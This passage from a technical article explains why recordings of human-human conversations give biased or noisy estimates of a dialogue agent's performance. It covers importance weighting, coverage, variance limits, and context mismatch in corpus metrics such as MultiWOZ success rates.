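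The errors also varied between systems. With accented speech, the success rate of xAI's agent fell by 38% from its level in clear conditions, while that of Google's agent barely changed. If someone evaluated Google's agent with recordings of xAI's agent, many customers in the recordings would be repeating themselves because of a problem that Google's agent barely has.

Some recorded failures are caused by flaws in the test. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) lists problems in the airline tasks of the original τ-bench, including supposedly correct answers that broke the airline's own rules and simulated customers who confused the direction of a flight. τ²-bench may still have some of these flaws, so the 54 wrongful conversations are better evidence of the kinds of errors agents make than of the exact number of errors.

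The best agents now complete far more of these tasks than Qwen3-235B did, but an agent that does better than people also departs from how human agents behave. In the Dallas conversation, the human agent never asked about the customer's price limit. A more thorough agent would ask, and other customers in AirDialogue do state a limit, so the corpus gives some idea of how people answer. But suppose the agent compares all 30 flights and mentions that returning a day later would save $300. The search tool in AirDialogue returned only flights that met the conditions the human agent had entered, so human agents had little occasion to suggest this, and the recordings would contain few reactions to it.

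The imitation bound does not distinguish improvements from mistakes, since ε counts every difference from the expert. It limits how much worse than the expert the agent can be, but not how much better. As agents improve, a growing share of the conversations that human recordings don't cover may be good. An evaluation that penalised every unfamiliar state would then underrate the best agents.

### Whether people talk differently to a machine

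In addition to discussing understanding errors, Williams and Young observed in 2007 that people take turns in much richer ways with each other than with a machine. They concluded that human-human conversations were not appropriate data for building dialogue systems. Serban and colleagues add that a person's expectations and the interface also affect how the conversation goes.

In 2007 this applied mainly to phone systems with poor speech recognition. Recognition has since improved a great deal, and typed conversations avoid mishearing, but the point about turn-taking still holds for voice agents. Ray and colleagues describe a three-minute call in which a simulated customer wants to exchange a jigsaw puzzle. The agent talks over her opening sentence. When she interrupts it to say she wants to deal with the jigsaw first, it stops talking but stays silent for five seconds, so she has to speak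 again. Later it replies to a remark she made to someone else in the room. A human agent might make any one of these mistakes, but the researchers counted five interruptions by the agent in that one call.

People may also adjust their style when they know that a machine is listening. Zhang and Yu (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, compared what customers wrote to human agents with what they wrote to chatbots built on language models, using real service chats. Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, a language model, scored each message from 1 to 5 on six qualities:

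| Quality of the customer's message | Score with human agents, relative to chatbots | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Politeness and formality | +14.5% | Yes |
| Grammar | +5.3% | Yes |
| Variety of vocabulary | +1.4% | Yes |
| Informativeness | −0.5% | No |
| Clarity of the request | −0.5% | No |
| Strength of emotion | −0.9% | No |

Customers were blunter with chatbots but gave them about as much information. This helps evaluation, because whether an agent books the right flight depends more on what customers tell it than on how politely they do so. The data are private, and Zhang and Yu report only relative differences. If the average politeness score with chatbots were 3, a difference of 14.5% would be less than half a point. Customers who reach a human agent may also have different problems from those who stay with a chatbot, and a comparison of ordinary service chats cannot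 easily separate the effect of those problems from the effect of talking to a machine. Zhang and Yu cite an earlier study that varied whether a chat service disclosed that people were involved. Customers who knew wrote longer messages and more complex sentences, so believing that people are involved seems to have some effect by itself.

Zhang and Yu also tested whether the difference in style affects a program's performance. They trained a model on 13,000 opening messages that customers had sent to human agents, then had it identify what the customer wanted in 1,357 messages sent to chatbots. Adding rewritten versions of the training messages, some terse and some very formal, improved its accuracy by 2.9%. Training only on terse versions, which should have looked most like chatbot messages, reduced accuracy by 2.6%, possibly because the rewriting went too far. It lowered the grammar scores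 by 15.8%, about three times the real difference. Rewriting the incoming chatbot messages to sound as if customers had written them to a person also reduced accuracy, by 1.9%. All these effects are small compared with the effect of an agent's errors.

Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, reached a conclusion that seems to conflict with Zhang and Yu's. She studied accommodation, the tendency of people to pick up the wording of whoever they are talking to, in conversations between people and ChatGPT in eight languages. For comparison, she used two English collections of human conversations, one of everyday conversations and one of technical support chats.

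Blevins measures accommodation as the probability that a person's message contains a feature, such as an article or a pronoun, when the message it answers contains that feature, minus the probability that the person's message contains it in general. A score of 0.035 means that the feature is 3.5 percentage points more common in replies to messages that have it than in that person's messages overall. For common function words, people scored 0.035 with ChatGPT, 0.036 in everyday human conversations and about 0.02 in the support chats. For nouns, the scores were 0.141, 0.132 and about 0.10. Blevins concludes that people accommodate language models much as they accommodate each other.

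The two findings are compatible. Zhang and Yu measured how politely and grammatically people write, and Blevins measured accommodation, or how closely people's wording follows their partner's. A customer can be blunt with a chatbot throughout and still repeat its word for a fare class. In the formula for policy value, a general change in style affects μ because it already changes the opening message. Accommodation is one part of U, the way people respond to what the agent has just said.

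Even if their accommodation is stable, customers may write different messages to a machine because it gives them different wording to follow. ChatGPT picked up its users' function words at about twice the rate they picked up its own, and their nouns at more than three times the rate. The one clear exception to the stability was negation, such as "not" and "never", where people scored 0.081 with ChatGPT and close to zero with other people. Blevins suggests this may be because ChatGPT follows its users' negations so strongly, with a score of 0.213.

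Her human conversations are all in English and cover different topics from the ChatGPT conversations, which involve only GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. Neither she nor Zhang and Yu looked separately at conversations in which the agent had made a mistake, where reactions matter most to an evaluation. Customers may adapt their wording to an agent's in the normal way and still give up on it sooner than they would on a person.

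Blevins also offers an explanation for an older result that disagrees with hers. In 2021, Bhatt and Rios found that people accommodated bots differently than they accommodated other people, and attributed this to their systems' often incoherent replies. Blevins suggests that people's unconscious habits of conversation take over once a system is coherent enough. If she is right, recordings of people talking to each other may be a better guide to how customers' wording responds to a current agent than recordings of people talking to the chatbots of 2021.

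## Why reweighting cannot supply missing conversations

A corpus of human conversations has too few of the states that a dialogue agent creates and too many of those it avoids. Importance weighting, also known as importance sampling, is meant to correct this imbalance. It averages the scores of the recorded conversations, giving more weight to those the target agent would have often and less to those it would rarely have. The method works when the recordings contain a reasonable number of every kind of conversation the agent produces. It cannot make up for conversations that nobody recorded, because it only changes how much each recorded conversation counts.

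### Deriving the weight

The policy value is an average over the conversations that the target agent would have. Let b be the behaviour policy, which here means the reply probabilities of the human agents, and let P<sub>b</sub>(h) be the chance that a human agent and a customer have the conversation h. Multiplying and dividing each term of the policy value by P<sub>b</sub>(h) leaves it unchanged:

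$$V(\pi)=\sum_h P_\pi(h)\,R(h)=\sum_h P_b(h)\,\frac{P_\pi(h)}{P_b(h)}\,R(h)$$

The right-hand side is an average over conversations with human agents, in which a ratio multiplies each score. That ratio is the weight w(h). Both of its probabilities are products with one factor per message. The customer's factors, μ and U, appear in both and cancel, which leaves only the agents' replies:

$$w(h)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{b(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

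The cancellation is the method's main attraction, because nobody has a formula for how customers behave. Liu and colleagues derive the same weight for agents built on language models. The cancellation is only approximate in a human-human corpus, because customers write somewhat differently to chatbots than to people, so the factors for the two situations are not quite equal.

There are two common ways to average the weighted scores. The plain estimate divides their sum by the number of conversations n. The self-normalised estimate divides by the sum of the weights instead:

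$$\hat V_{\text{plain}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i R_i \qquad\qquad \hat V_{\text{self}}=\frac{\sum_i w_i R_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

The plain estimate is unbiased, meaning that it would be right on average over many repeated collections of recordings. The self-normalised estimate has a small bias that shrinks as the data grow, but it is often steadier and always stays within the range of the recorded scores. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang and Li, 2015) also describes a turn-by-turn version, which multiplies each turn's score only by the ratios up to that turn. (This is Nan Jiang, not the Jiang who developed ENIGMA.) The turn-by-turn version is less noisy when every turn has a score, but a booking has only one score, at the end, so it gives the same result as the plain estimate.

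### An agent that skips the confirmation

Suppose human agents fail to confirm the travel date in 1% of conversations, and a target agent that is otherwise identical fails to do so in 40%. Bookings succeed 98% of the time after a confirmation and 30% without one.

| | Human agents | Target agent | Weight | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirms the date | 99% | 60% | 0.61 | 98% |
| Skips the confirmation | 1% | 40% | 40 | 30% |
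| Policy value | 97.3% | 70.8% | | |

A developer has 1,000 recordings of the human agents. Averaging their scores gives 97.3%, which is the humans' value and far above the agent's. About 990 of the recordings include a confirmation, and each of these gets a weight of 0.60/0.99, or about 0.61. The other ten each get a weight of 0.40/0.01, or 40. If three of those ten bookings succeeded, the weighted estimate is 0.588 from the confirmed conversations plus 0.12 from the unconfirmed ones, or 70.8%, which is exactly the agent's value.

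But this result depends heavily on ten conversations. If two of them had succeeded instead of three, the estimate would have been 66.8%. Across samples of 1,000 recordings, the plain estimate has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. With 1,000 live conversations with the target agent, the margin would be about three points.

The usual measure of this loss is the effective sample size, which *Stable Asynchrony* (2026), a paper on training language models, traces to work by Kong in the early 1990s:

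$$\text{ESS}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

The effective sample size equals n when all the weights are equal and approaches 1 when a single conversation has almost all the weight. In the example, the weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to about 16,364, so the effective sample size is about 61. The 1,000 recordings are roughly as informative as 61 live conversations with the target agent.

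Practitioners often clip large weights, lowering every weight above some limit to that limit. In the example, a limit of 10 raises the effective sample size from 61 to about 359, but it also raises the self-normalised estimate from 70.8% to 88.3%, because the clipped weights make the agent look more like the human agents than it is.

### When no human agent ever skips

Now suppose the human agents always confirm. All 1,000 recordings then get the same weight, 0.60, and the self-normalised estimate is 98%, about 27 points too high. This error can't be detected from the recordings alone. The effective sample size is 1,000, the highest possible value, because it measures only how evenly the weight is spread among the existing recordings.

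The missing condition is coverage, which Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020) call overlap in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*. Coverage holds if, in every state the target policy reaches, the behaviour policy has some chance of giving every reply the target policy might give. In this version of the example, it fails for 40% of the agent's conversations. The recordings establish only that the other 60% succeed 98% of the time, so the agent's true success rate could be anywhere between 58.8% and 98.8%.

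The one warning sign is that the weights average 0.60, when over many samples they would average 1 if coverage held. The self-normalised estimate does not show this, because it divides by the sum of the weights. The plain estimate would be 58.8%, the bottom of the possible range, because it counts every unrecorded conversation as a failure.

A low average weight doesn't tell a developer whether more human recordings would eventually include the missing conversations. Suppose the humans skip the confirmation in one conversation in a thousand. Coverage then holds, but 37% of samples of 1,000 recordings contain no skipped confirmation, and in those samples the weights also average 0.60.

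In *Beyond IPS*, Malmir, Radwan and colleagues (2026) propose a way to account for missing coverage when choosing between systems that select advertisements at Meta. They train a classifier to tell which system picked an advertisement for a user, and use its output to estimate the density ratio, which is how many times as often something occurs under the target policy as in the recorded data. If the classifier gives a 60% chance that a choice came from the new system and 20% that it came from the old one, the ratio is 3. They also prove an upper limit on the error of their estimates. With enough data, the only part of that limit that remains comes from choices the old system almost never made. When a new system makes many such choices, they recommend a live A/B test.

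The advertising problem is easier than dialogue in one respect. Malmir and colleagues can show the new system the same users that the old one saw, because a system's choice does not affect which user comes next. But a dialogue agent's replies determine which states it will face. A developer can run the agent on recorded states and see how often it would skip a confirmation, but cannot see the states that would follow.

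### Longer conversations

Weights also become unstable when coverage holds and the agent makes no mistakes at all. Suppose that on each turn an agent can choose between two equally good wordings. Human agents use wording A 80% of the time and wording B 20% of the time, while the target agent uses each half the time. The ratio is 0.625 for A and 2.5 for B. Its average square is

$$0.8\times 0.625^2+0.2\times 2.5^2=1.5625$$

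and the number of recordings needed for each effective conversation is this figure raised to the power of the number of turns. With five turns it is about 9. With ten turns it is 87, so 1,000 recordings are worth about 12 live conversations. With 20 turns it is about 7,500, and with 60, the typical number of agent turns in a long support call, it is about 400 billion. All of this comes from a difference in wording that has no effect on the bookings.

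Real agents differ from each other far more than this. Liu and colleagues compared pairs of language-model agents on four tasks, including web shopping and answering questions from documents. When the agent under evaluation took a random action half the time, the weights of whole task attempts spanned roughly 16 to 30 orders of magnitude. In the longer tasks, the self-normalised estimate depended almost entirely on one recorded attempt. On a simulated household task, it could not rank better and worse versions of an agent, with a rank correlation of 0. The plain estimate usually ranked them in the wrong order, with an average correlation of −0.61. Both estimates used the exact probabilities of the recorded actions, which a developer often lacks.

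Medical records are a closer parallel to human-human conversations, since people also made the recorded decisions. Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, used hospital records to evaluate language models that recommend doses of fluids and blood-pressure drugs for sepsis patients. They warn that multiplying the ratios over a whole hospital stay can concentrate the weight on a few patients. Their models choose among only 25 dose combinations every four hours, whereas a dialogue agent can write any sentence.

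Gonuguntla (2026), in *The Replay Gap*, measured how soon two agents' actions diverge. She stopped software-engineering agents partway through a task and had a different language model take over. When the switch came early, the new model's first action differed from the original's in 74–77% of cases. When the same model continued, its first action differed in 6–35% of cases because of randomness in running it. She expects importance weighting to fail over 50 steps, both for the reason in the wording example and because the recorded agent would almost never have written most of the new agent's actions.

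### A limit that applies to every unbiased method

A cleverer method might be expected to get more out of the same recordings. Jiang and Li proved that there is a limit to this. Their result covers problems in which the state is the whole history and the score comes at the end, which is also how dialogue works. For any unbiased estimate from n recorded conversations, the variance is at least

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{T+1}\mathbb{E}_b\!\left[\rho_{1:t-1}^{\,2}\;\mathrm{Var}_t\big(V(s_t)\big)\right]$$

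The variance is the average squared distance between an unbiased estimate and the true value. The formula has two main parts:

- **The ratio.** ρ<sub>1:t−1</sub> is the product of the per-turn ratios for the agent's first t − 1 replies. It is large for conversations that the target agent has much more often than the human agents do.
- **The uncertainty about the customer.** V(s<sub>t</sub>) is the average final score that the target agent would earn from state s<sub>t</sub>, and Var<sub>t</sub> measures how much this depends on what the customer says next. For the last term, V is simply the final score.

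The limit is therefore high when the agent often reaches states that are rare in the recordings and the outcome from those states is uncertain. If every skipped confirmation led to a failure, a few examples would be enough to show it.

In the example, the agent makes one relevant decision. Let b be the rate at which human agents skip the confirmation. The skipped conversations contribute

$$b\left(\frac{0.4}{b}\right)^2\times 0.3\times 0.7=\frac{0.0336}{b}$$

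to the sum. With b at 1%, this is 3.36, while the confirmed conversations add less than 0.01. The best possible margin of error for 1,000 recordings is about 11 percentage points, only slightly better than the 13 points of the plain estimate. To match 1,000 live conversations, a developer would need about 16,300 human recordings. If b were 0.1%, the number would be about 163,000. As b approaches zero the limit grows without end.

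Jiang and Li also developed the doubly robust estimator, which starts from a critic's prediction of the score and uses the weights only to correct the critic's errors. It reaches the limit if the critic is perfect. In the example, though, a perfect critic would have to predict that 30% of bookings succeed without a confirmation, and the recordings contain only ten conversations from which to learn this.

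The limit applies only to methods that make no assumptions about how conversations resemble each other. A biased method can have a smaller error if it assumes, for instance, that similar states lead to similar outcomes. Jiang and Li warn that each such assumption makes the estimate less credible, because the resulting error is hard to measure from the data.

### Why dialogue needs comparisons between similar texts

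In many reinforcement learning problems, an agent can reach the same state in several ways. A robot can go around a table on the left or on the right and arrive at the same door. If the recorded robot usually went left and the new one usually goes right, the weights on their whole paths will be extreme. But both robots reach the door equally often, so the density ratio at the door is 1. For this reason, one family of methods weights states instead of whole paths. *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (Taufiq, 2025) describes this approach as a remedy for the instability that comes with long sequences.

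Dialogue does not allow this shortcut if the state is the whole conversation. Each transcript has only one possible past, namely the messages in it, so there is only one way to reach each state. The customer's factors cancel as before, and the density ratio of a state and reply equals the product of all the per-turn ratios so far:

$$\frac{d^{\pi}(s_t,a_t)}{d^{b}(s_t,a_t)}=\prod_{i=1}^{t}\frac{\pi(a_i\mid s_i)}{b(a_i\mid s_i)}$$

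Here d<sup>π</sup> and d<sup>b</sup> are the frequencies of the state and reply under the target and behaviour policies. Weighting states therefore gives the same extreme numbers as weighting whole conversations.

The only way to avoid this problem is to treat different transcripts as similar. In the example with two wordings, ten turns produce 1,024 sequences of wordings, and a program that compares transcripts literally treats each as a different state. If the program instead groups them all into one state, "the agent knows the dates and airports", both policies reach that state equally often and all 1,000 recordings count fully. Jiang and Li show that their limit becomes less severe when several histories count as the same state. ENIGMA uses a pretrained language model to find such similarities.

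A program can also merge different states. Liu and colleagues point out that two texts which differ only by a negation may look nearly the same to a general-purpose language model and still lead to very different outcomes. In booking, "before 6 p.m." and "not before 6 p.m." are such a pair. Some methods compare the agent's replies by numerical summaries of their meaning instead of their exact words. Taufiq notes that these methods reduce the noise but depend on an assumption about the summaries that does not hold in general. For instance, if a summary ignored whether a reply repeats the date, the method would treat a skipped confirmation like any other reply and hide the agent's main fault.

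Similarity can also be measured only against conversations in the recordings. If no human agent ever skipped a confirmation, the most similar recorded conversations are ones in which the agent confirmed, and 98% of those succeeded. A language model may have learned from other text that unconfirmed dates cause trouble, but its estimate would then be based on that text, not the recordings.

### Early evidence from chat replies

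Lowe, Noseworthy and colleagues (2017), in *Towards an Automatic Turing Test*, tested how well a learned scorer works on an unfamiliar agent. They collected 4,104 replies to Twitter conversations from four sources: two programs that picked existing replies, one that wrote its own, and people. Human raters scored each reply from 1 to 5. They then trained a small neural network, ADEM, to predict these scores from the conversation, the reply and a reference reply written by a person.

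When ADEM's training data included all four sources of replies, its scores had a correlation of 0.44 with the human ratings. The researchers then retrained it four times, leaving out a different source each time. The average correlation was 0.37 on test replies from all four sources, but 0.13 on replies from the missing source alone. When the missing source was one of the two programs that picked existing replies, the correlation on its replies was only 0.03.

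These figures, 0.37 and 0.13, come from the same training runs, each of which left out one source, and only the test replies differ. Jiang and colleagues nevertheless describe 0.37 as the correlation when the data include the agent under evaluation and 0.13 as the correlation when they do not, and cite this as evidence that such a method works only if the agent is included. Replies from a single source probably also vary less in quality than a mixture of good and bad sources, and this alone would lower the correlation. Jiang and colleagues add that 0.13 is below the correlation of 0.27 between a reply's length and its rating, but the 0.27 comes from the mixed test replies.

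The drop therefore suggests that missing coverage matters but does not measure its effect. Each source had only about 150 test replies, so the correlation for each is imprecise, and Lowe and colleagues concluded that ADEM generalized to three of the four missing sources. They also scored single replies, which avoids the harder problem of conversation states created by an agent's own earlier replies.

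### Nobody knows the probability of a human reply

The calculations so far require the developer to know b, the probability that a human agent would give each reply. A program can log the probabilities of its own replies, but a person can't, so the developer has to estimate b from the recordings.

If there are only two choices, estimating the probabilities from the recordings can be an advantage. In *Importance Sampling Policy Evaluation with an Estimated Behavior Policy*, Hanna, Niekum and Stone (2018) found that probabilities estimated from the same recordings often give more accurate results than the true ones. In the confirmation example, suppose that by chance 13 of the 1,000 human agents skip the confirmation instead of ten. With the true rate of 1%, each of the 13 gets a weight of 40, so together they count for 520 conversations instead of the correct 400. With the observed rate of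 1.3%, each gets a weight of about 30.8, and together they count for 400.

A developer can estimate from recordings how often agents skip a confirmation, but not how often they write a particular sentence, because most sentences occur only once. Suppose human agents confirm a date with 1,000 different sentences, all equally likely, and the target agent always uses the same one. That sentence gets a ratio of 1,000 and the others get 0, so reweighting discards almost every good recording, even though all the sentences do the same job.

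A model trained on the recorded replies gives approximate probabilities for them. *Behaviour Policy Estimation in Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2018) found that estimates of policy value can be very inaccurate if this model is poorly calibrated. A model is well calibrated if replies to which it gives a 20% chance occur about 20% of the time. On the study's medical data, a simple method that looked up similar past cases was better calibrated than the more elaborate models and led to better estimates of policy value.

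These errors multiply over a conversation. If a model underestimates the probability of each human reply enough to make every ratio 10% too large, the conversation's weight is 2.6 times too large after ten agent turns and about 300 times too large after 60. Errors often cancel out in practice, but *Representation Balancing MDPs for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2018) proved that the bias can grow exponentially with the number of steps in the worst case.

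A developer can avoid some of this by ignoring the exact words and sorting replies into a few types, as *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* does. In that pilot study, seven students talked with a health coach built on a language model and rated 280 of its replies. The researchers described each reply only by which tool the coach used (web search, code, email or none) and whether it answered briefly or in detail. They then estimated how well a different rule for making these two choices would have done.

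The coach was a program, but its logs did not include the probabilities of its choices, so the researchers estimated them with a model. The average gap between predicted and observed rates was 0.157 for the choice of tool and 0.050 for the style. If the model gives a tool a 30% chance in situations where the coach uses it 45% of the time, the weight is 1.5 times as large as it should be. The researchers clipped weights at 50, which affected at most 0.29% of them.

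A coach that always uses a tool scored 0.304 overall, against 0.044 for one that never does, but the uncertainty ranges overlap. The coach without tools scored slightly higher on both objective results and user satisfaction. It fell behind only when these were combined using weights that depend on how much each user knows about health. The study also reports that constant tool use would harm users with little health knowledge and high confidence, but with seven people in four groups, this finding may reflect one or two individuals.

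The researchers treat each turn as a separate decision and "do not claim unbiased long-horizon policy value". Their method estimates how a different choice would have done in the states that the old coach reached, but ignores how that choice would have changed the rest of the conversation. They also acknowledge that the reconstructed probabilities may bias the results and that the sample is small and demographically narrow. This was a favourable case, because the behaviour policy was a program and there were only eight combinations of tool and style.

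### What the human agent knew

Even with perfect estimates of b from the transcripts, reweighting can give the wrong value if human agents act on information that the transcripts omit. Suppose that human agents skip the confirmation only when they hear the customer reading the date from a printed invitation. These customers rarely get the date wrong, so eight of the ten unconfirmed bookings succeed. The estimate for the target agent becomes 0.6 × 98% + 0.4 × 80%, or 90.8%. But the target agent skips the confirmation with all kinds of customers, so its true value is still 70.8%.

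Collecting more recordings does not help, because even with a million conversations the estimate would still be 90.8%, only with a smaller margin of error. Importance weighting assumes that the agent's choice depended only on the recorded state and on chance. Taufiq calls this assumption "no unmeasured confounding" and explains that without it, even unlimited data may not reveal the effect of an action.

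Namkoong and colleagues argue that the assumption is almost always false when the behaviour policy is unknown. Doctors, for example, act on how a patient looks and what the patient says, and little of this ends up in the records. If hidden information affects every decision, even a small influence on each one can cause bias that grows exponentially with the number of decisions.

This method applies when the hidden information affects only one decision. For example, a doctor might use unrecorded information to decide whether to give antibiotics, then follow a standard protocol. A support agent might likewise check a customer's account to decide whether to offer a refund, then follow a script. The developer assumes a limit on how strongly the hidden information could have influenced that decision, and the method calculates the lowest and highest policy values consistent with the recordings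 and that limit. This range can miss the true value if the limit is too low.

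## Scoring an agent's replies inside recorded conversations

Reweighting keeps the recorded replies and changes how much each conversation counts. A simpler and more common method is to have the dialogue agent write new replies at points in the recordings. A developer gives the dialogue agent everything said before one of the human agent's replies and scores the reply it writes. The developer repeats this for each later reply by the human agent.

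No customer has to take part, because the customer's messages are already in the file. The developer also does not need to know the probability of any human reply. However, the customer was answering the human agent, and the dialogue agent may have written something quite different. How much harm this does depends on whether the developer scores each reply separately or treats all the replies as one conversation.

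### Comparing the agent's words with the human agent's

BLEU, which Papineni and colleagues published in 2002 as a test of machine translation, measures how many words and phrases a reply shares with the human one:

$$\text{BLEU}=B\,(p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4}$$

Here p<sub>1</sub> is the proportion of the reply's single words that also occur in the human reply, p<sub>2</sub> is the proportion of its two-word sequences that do, and so on up to four words. B lowers the score if the reply is shorter than the human one, and is 1 otherwise.

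Suppose the clerk in the recording asked, "What day would you like to travel?" An agent that asks "What day would you like to return?" scores 0.71, even if the customer wants a one-way ticket. An agent that asks "When are you leaving?" scores 0, because it shares no two-word sequence with the clerk's question. Researchers usually pool the counts over a whole test set, so one such reply lowers the overall score without reducing it to zero.

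Translation tests can reduce this problem by providing several human versions of each sentence. Nekvinda and Dušek (2021), in *Shades of BLEU, Flavours of Success*, point out that MultiWOZ provides only one reply to each message, although a message probably has more good replies than a sentence has good translations. MultiWOZ clerks often answered similar conversation histories in different ways, so one clerk's replies would get a poor BLEU score against another's.

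Perplexity doesn't require the agent to write anything. The developer checks how much probability the agent's language model gives to each word of the human reply:

$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(w_i\mid s,\,w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\Big)$$

N is the number of words, w<sub>i</sub> is the i-th word and s is the state. A perplexity of 10 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words, so lower is better. Since perplexity measures how well the model predicts what a person wrote, an agent that would ask a useful question the clerks never asked gets a worse score. According to Lubis and colleagues, researchers recognised early on that BLEU and perplexity agree poorly with people's judgements.

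### Match and success rates

Neither measure shows whether a customer would have got the right booking, so researchers who use MultiWOZ report two other rates. Each conversation has a goal that covers one or more topics, such as a hotel and a train. The match rate, also called the inform rate, is the proportion of conversations in which the last venue or train the agent offered on every topic meets the tourist's conditions. The success rate is the proportion in which the agent also gave all the details the tourist needed, such as a phone number. The human clerks had a match rate of 90.4% and a success rate of 82.3%.

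The agent writes each reply after reading the recorded conversation up to that point. The scoring program then joins the agent's replies to the tourist's recorded messages and scores the resulting conversation, which never took place. Lubis and colleagues call this a pseudo-dialogue.

The replies contain placeholders instead of real names. When the placeholder for a hotel name appears, the program searches the database using the tourist's conditions so far and picks one of the results at random. An agent therefore can't lose marks for inventing a hotel, but it can lose them by chance. If the search returns four hotels and only three meet the goal, the agent fails a quarter of the time. Some researchers avoid this by counting a success if any of the results meets the goal, which gives the same system a different score.

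Nekvinda and Dušek found many such differences when they compared 13 systems. The systems used five styles of placeholder, and the placeholders matched across all systems in only 17.5% of the test replies that contained one. Seven of the 13 papers reported only BLEU, match and success, and just two had people hold full conversations with the system.

### Context mismatch

A pseudo-dialogue pairs the agent's replies with messages that a person wrote in reply to someone else. Suppose a recorded customer asks for a flight to Washington on 12 August. The clerk asks whether she prefers the morning or the afternoon, and she writes "Afternoon, please." The clerk then offers a flight at three o'clock, and she writes "Perfect, book it."

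The dialogue agent reads the user's first message and immediately offers a flight at six in the morning. At the next point in the transcript, it asks whether she has a price limit. Her replies in the pseudo-dialogue come from the transcript, so she answers the offer with "Afternoon, please" and the question about price with "Perfect, book it." The last flight the agent offered leaves at six in the morning, so it fails the match test. In a live conversation, she would probably have objected to the hour, and the agent could have found her a later flight.

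The agent also has few chances to make an offer. Once the clerk in the transcript has offered the three o'clock flight, the agent has no reason to offer one itself. Nekvinda and Dušek note that in practice it must name the venue or train on the one suitable turn. *Is MultiWOZ a Solved Task?* (2022) calls this problem "policy mismatch" and warns that it can penalise correct replies that follow a different approach from the clerk's.

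Context mismatch can also hide failures. Lubis and colleagues reproduce a pseudo-dialogue with LAVA, their earlier booking system. The tourist asks for a place to stay, and LAVA gives a hotel's address and phone number. The tourist asks about its star rating, and LAVA gives the phone number and postcode again. The tourist asks for something in a certain price range, and LAVA repeats its first reply word for word. The tourist stays polite because the recorded clerk answered each question properly. The conversation counts as a success because all the required details appear somewhere in LAVA's replies.

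Li, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Ditch the Gold Standard*, measured how often mismatch makes a recorded message unusable. They took 100 conversations from QuAC, a collection in which one person asks questions about a passage that only the other can see, and replaced the human answers with those of the best available program. After the replacement, 23% of the recorded questions no longer made sense or had a different correct answer. For example, one person asked whether the preacher Billy Graham retired "after his mumps diagnosis", although the program had not mentioned mumps.

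The most common fault was a word such as "it" or "he" that no longer referred to anything. In 37% of these cases, the program's previous answer was correct but different from the human one, so even a program that makes no mistakes would produce some mismatches.

### What happened when people used the same systems

Lubis and colleagues tested whether the corpus scores predict how well a system serves live users. They recruited paid workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk and gave each a randomly generated goal. The worker chatted with one of four systems, then said whether the system had met the goal and rated it from 1 to 5. They collected 400 conversations for each system.

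The four systems were AuGPT, LAVA, LAVA+PLAS and HDSA. AuGPT is built on the language model GPT-2. LAVA is a smaller neural network that learned partly by trial and error, with the corpus success rate as its reward. LAVA+PLAS is a version of LAVA that learned from a critic instead. HDSA chooses the type of reply before writing it.

| System | BLEU | Corpus match | Corpus success | Success with people | Rating by people |
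|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AuGPT | 0.17 | 83.3% | 67.2% | 90.75% | 4.34 |
| LAVA+PLAS | 0.14 | 88.3% | 73.4% | 63.0% | 3.34 |
| LAVA | 0.12 | 97.5% | 94.8% | 63.25% | 3.44 |
| HDSA | 0.20 | 88.9% | 74.5% | 55.25% | 3.09 |
| Human clerks | – | 90.4% | 82.3% | – | – |

LAVA's corpus success rate was 12.5 points higher than the human clerks', but LAVA satisfied fewer than two thirds of the people who used it. AuGPT had the lowest corpus success rate of the four systems but did by far the best with people. LAVA's corpus success rate was 27.6 points higher than AuGPT's, yet people preferred AuGPT by 27.5 points. With 400 conversations per system, the margins of error are below five points, so chance cannot explain the reversal.

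Context mismatch is only part of the explanation. LAVA was trained to maximise the corpus success rate, so its 94.8% mostly shows that the training worked. The corpus test also gave extra help to LAVA, LAVA+PLAS and HDSA. Nekvinda and Dušek explain that such systems receive the tourist's conditions from the corpus's labels, while AuGPT works them out itself. To talk with people, the three systems needed a separate program to track the conditions, and on MultiWOZ's test set this program got all of them right only 52% of the time.

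Across the four systems, the correlation between corpus success and human-judged success was −0.46. (The paper's table labels its figures as Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement between raters, but this one is an ordinary correlation across the four pairs of scores.) Lubis and colleagues conclude that corpus success has a moderate inverse correlation with human judgement, but four systems are too few to establish that. If the two scores were unrelated and normally distributed, a correlation at least this strong would occur by chance 54% of the time. Without AuGPT, the correlation is +0.48.

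BLEU's correlation of 0.34 with human-judged success is just as uncertain. The 24 flight-booking agents that Jiang and colleagues tested provide a better check of the correlation. The trial does establish that corpus success can rank two systems in the wrong order by a wide margin.

### Keeping the human agent's side of the conversation

A developer can avoid context mismatch by scoring each of the agent's replies separately. The agent always reads the recorded conversation, with the human agent's earlier replies in place of its own. Researchers call this supplying the correct history, or teacher forcing.

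*CONFETTI* (Alkhouli, Margatina and colleagues, 2025) uses this method to test whether language models call the right software functions during a conversation. Its 109 conversations cover tasks such as travel booking and human resources, with 86 functions in total. At each point where the recorded agent called a function, the model under test has to produce the call, and a program compares the function's name and details with the recorded ones. A second test compares the type of reply, such as asking for information or refusing a request. The models tested date from 2024, and the best scored just over 40% on function calls.

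Scoring each turn of a recorded conversation separately shows where an agent goes wrong. The researchers considered two alternatives, but a simulated user can make mistakes that obscure the agent's performance, and a fixed list of customer messages penalises an agent that takes another route to the same goal.

This method measures how well the agent replies in the human agent's states, which may differ from its own. If q(s, a) is the score of reply a in state s, the two averages are

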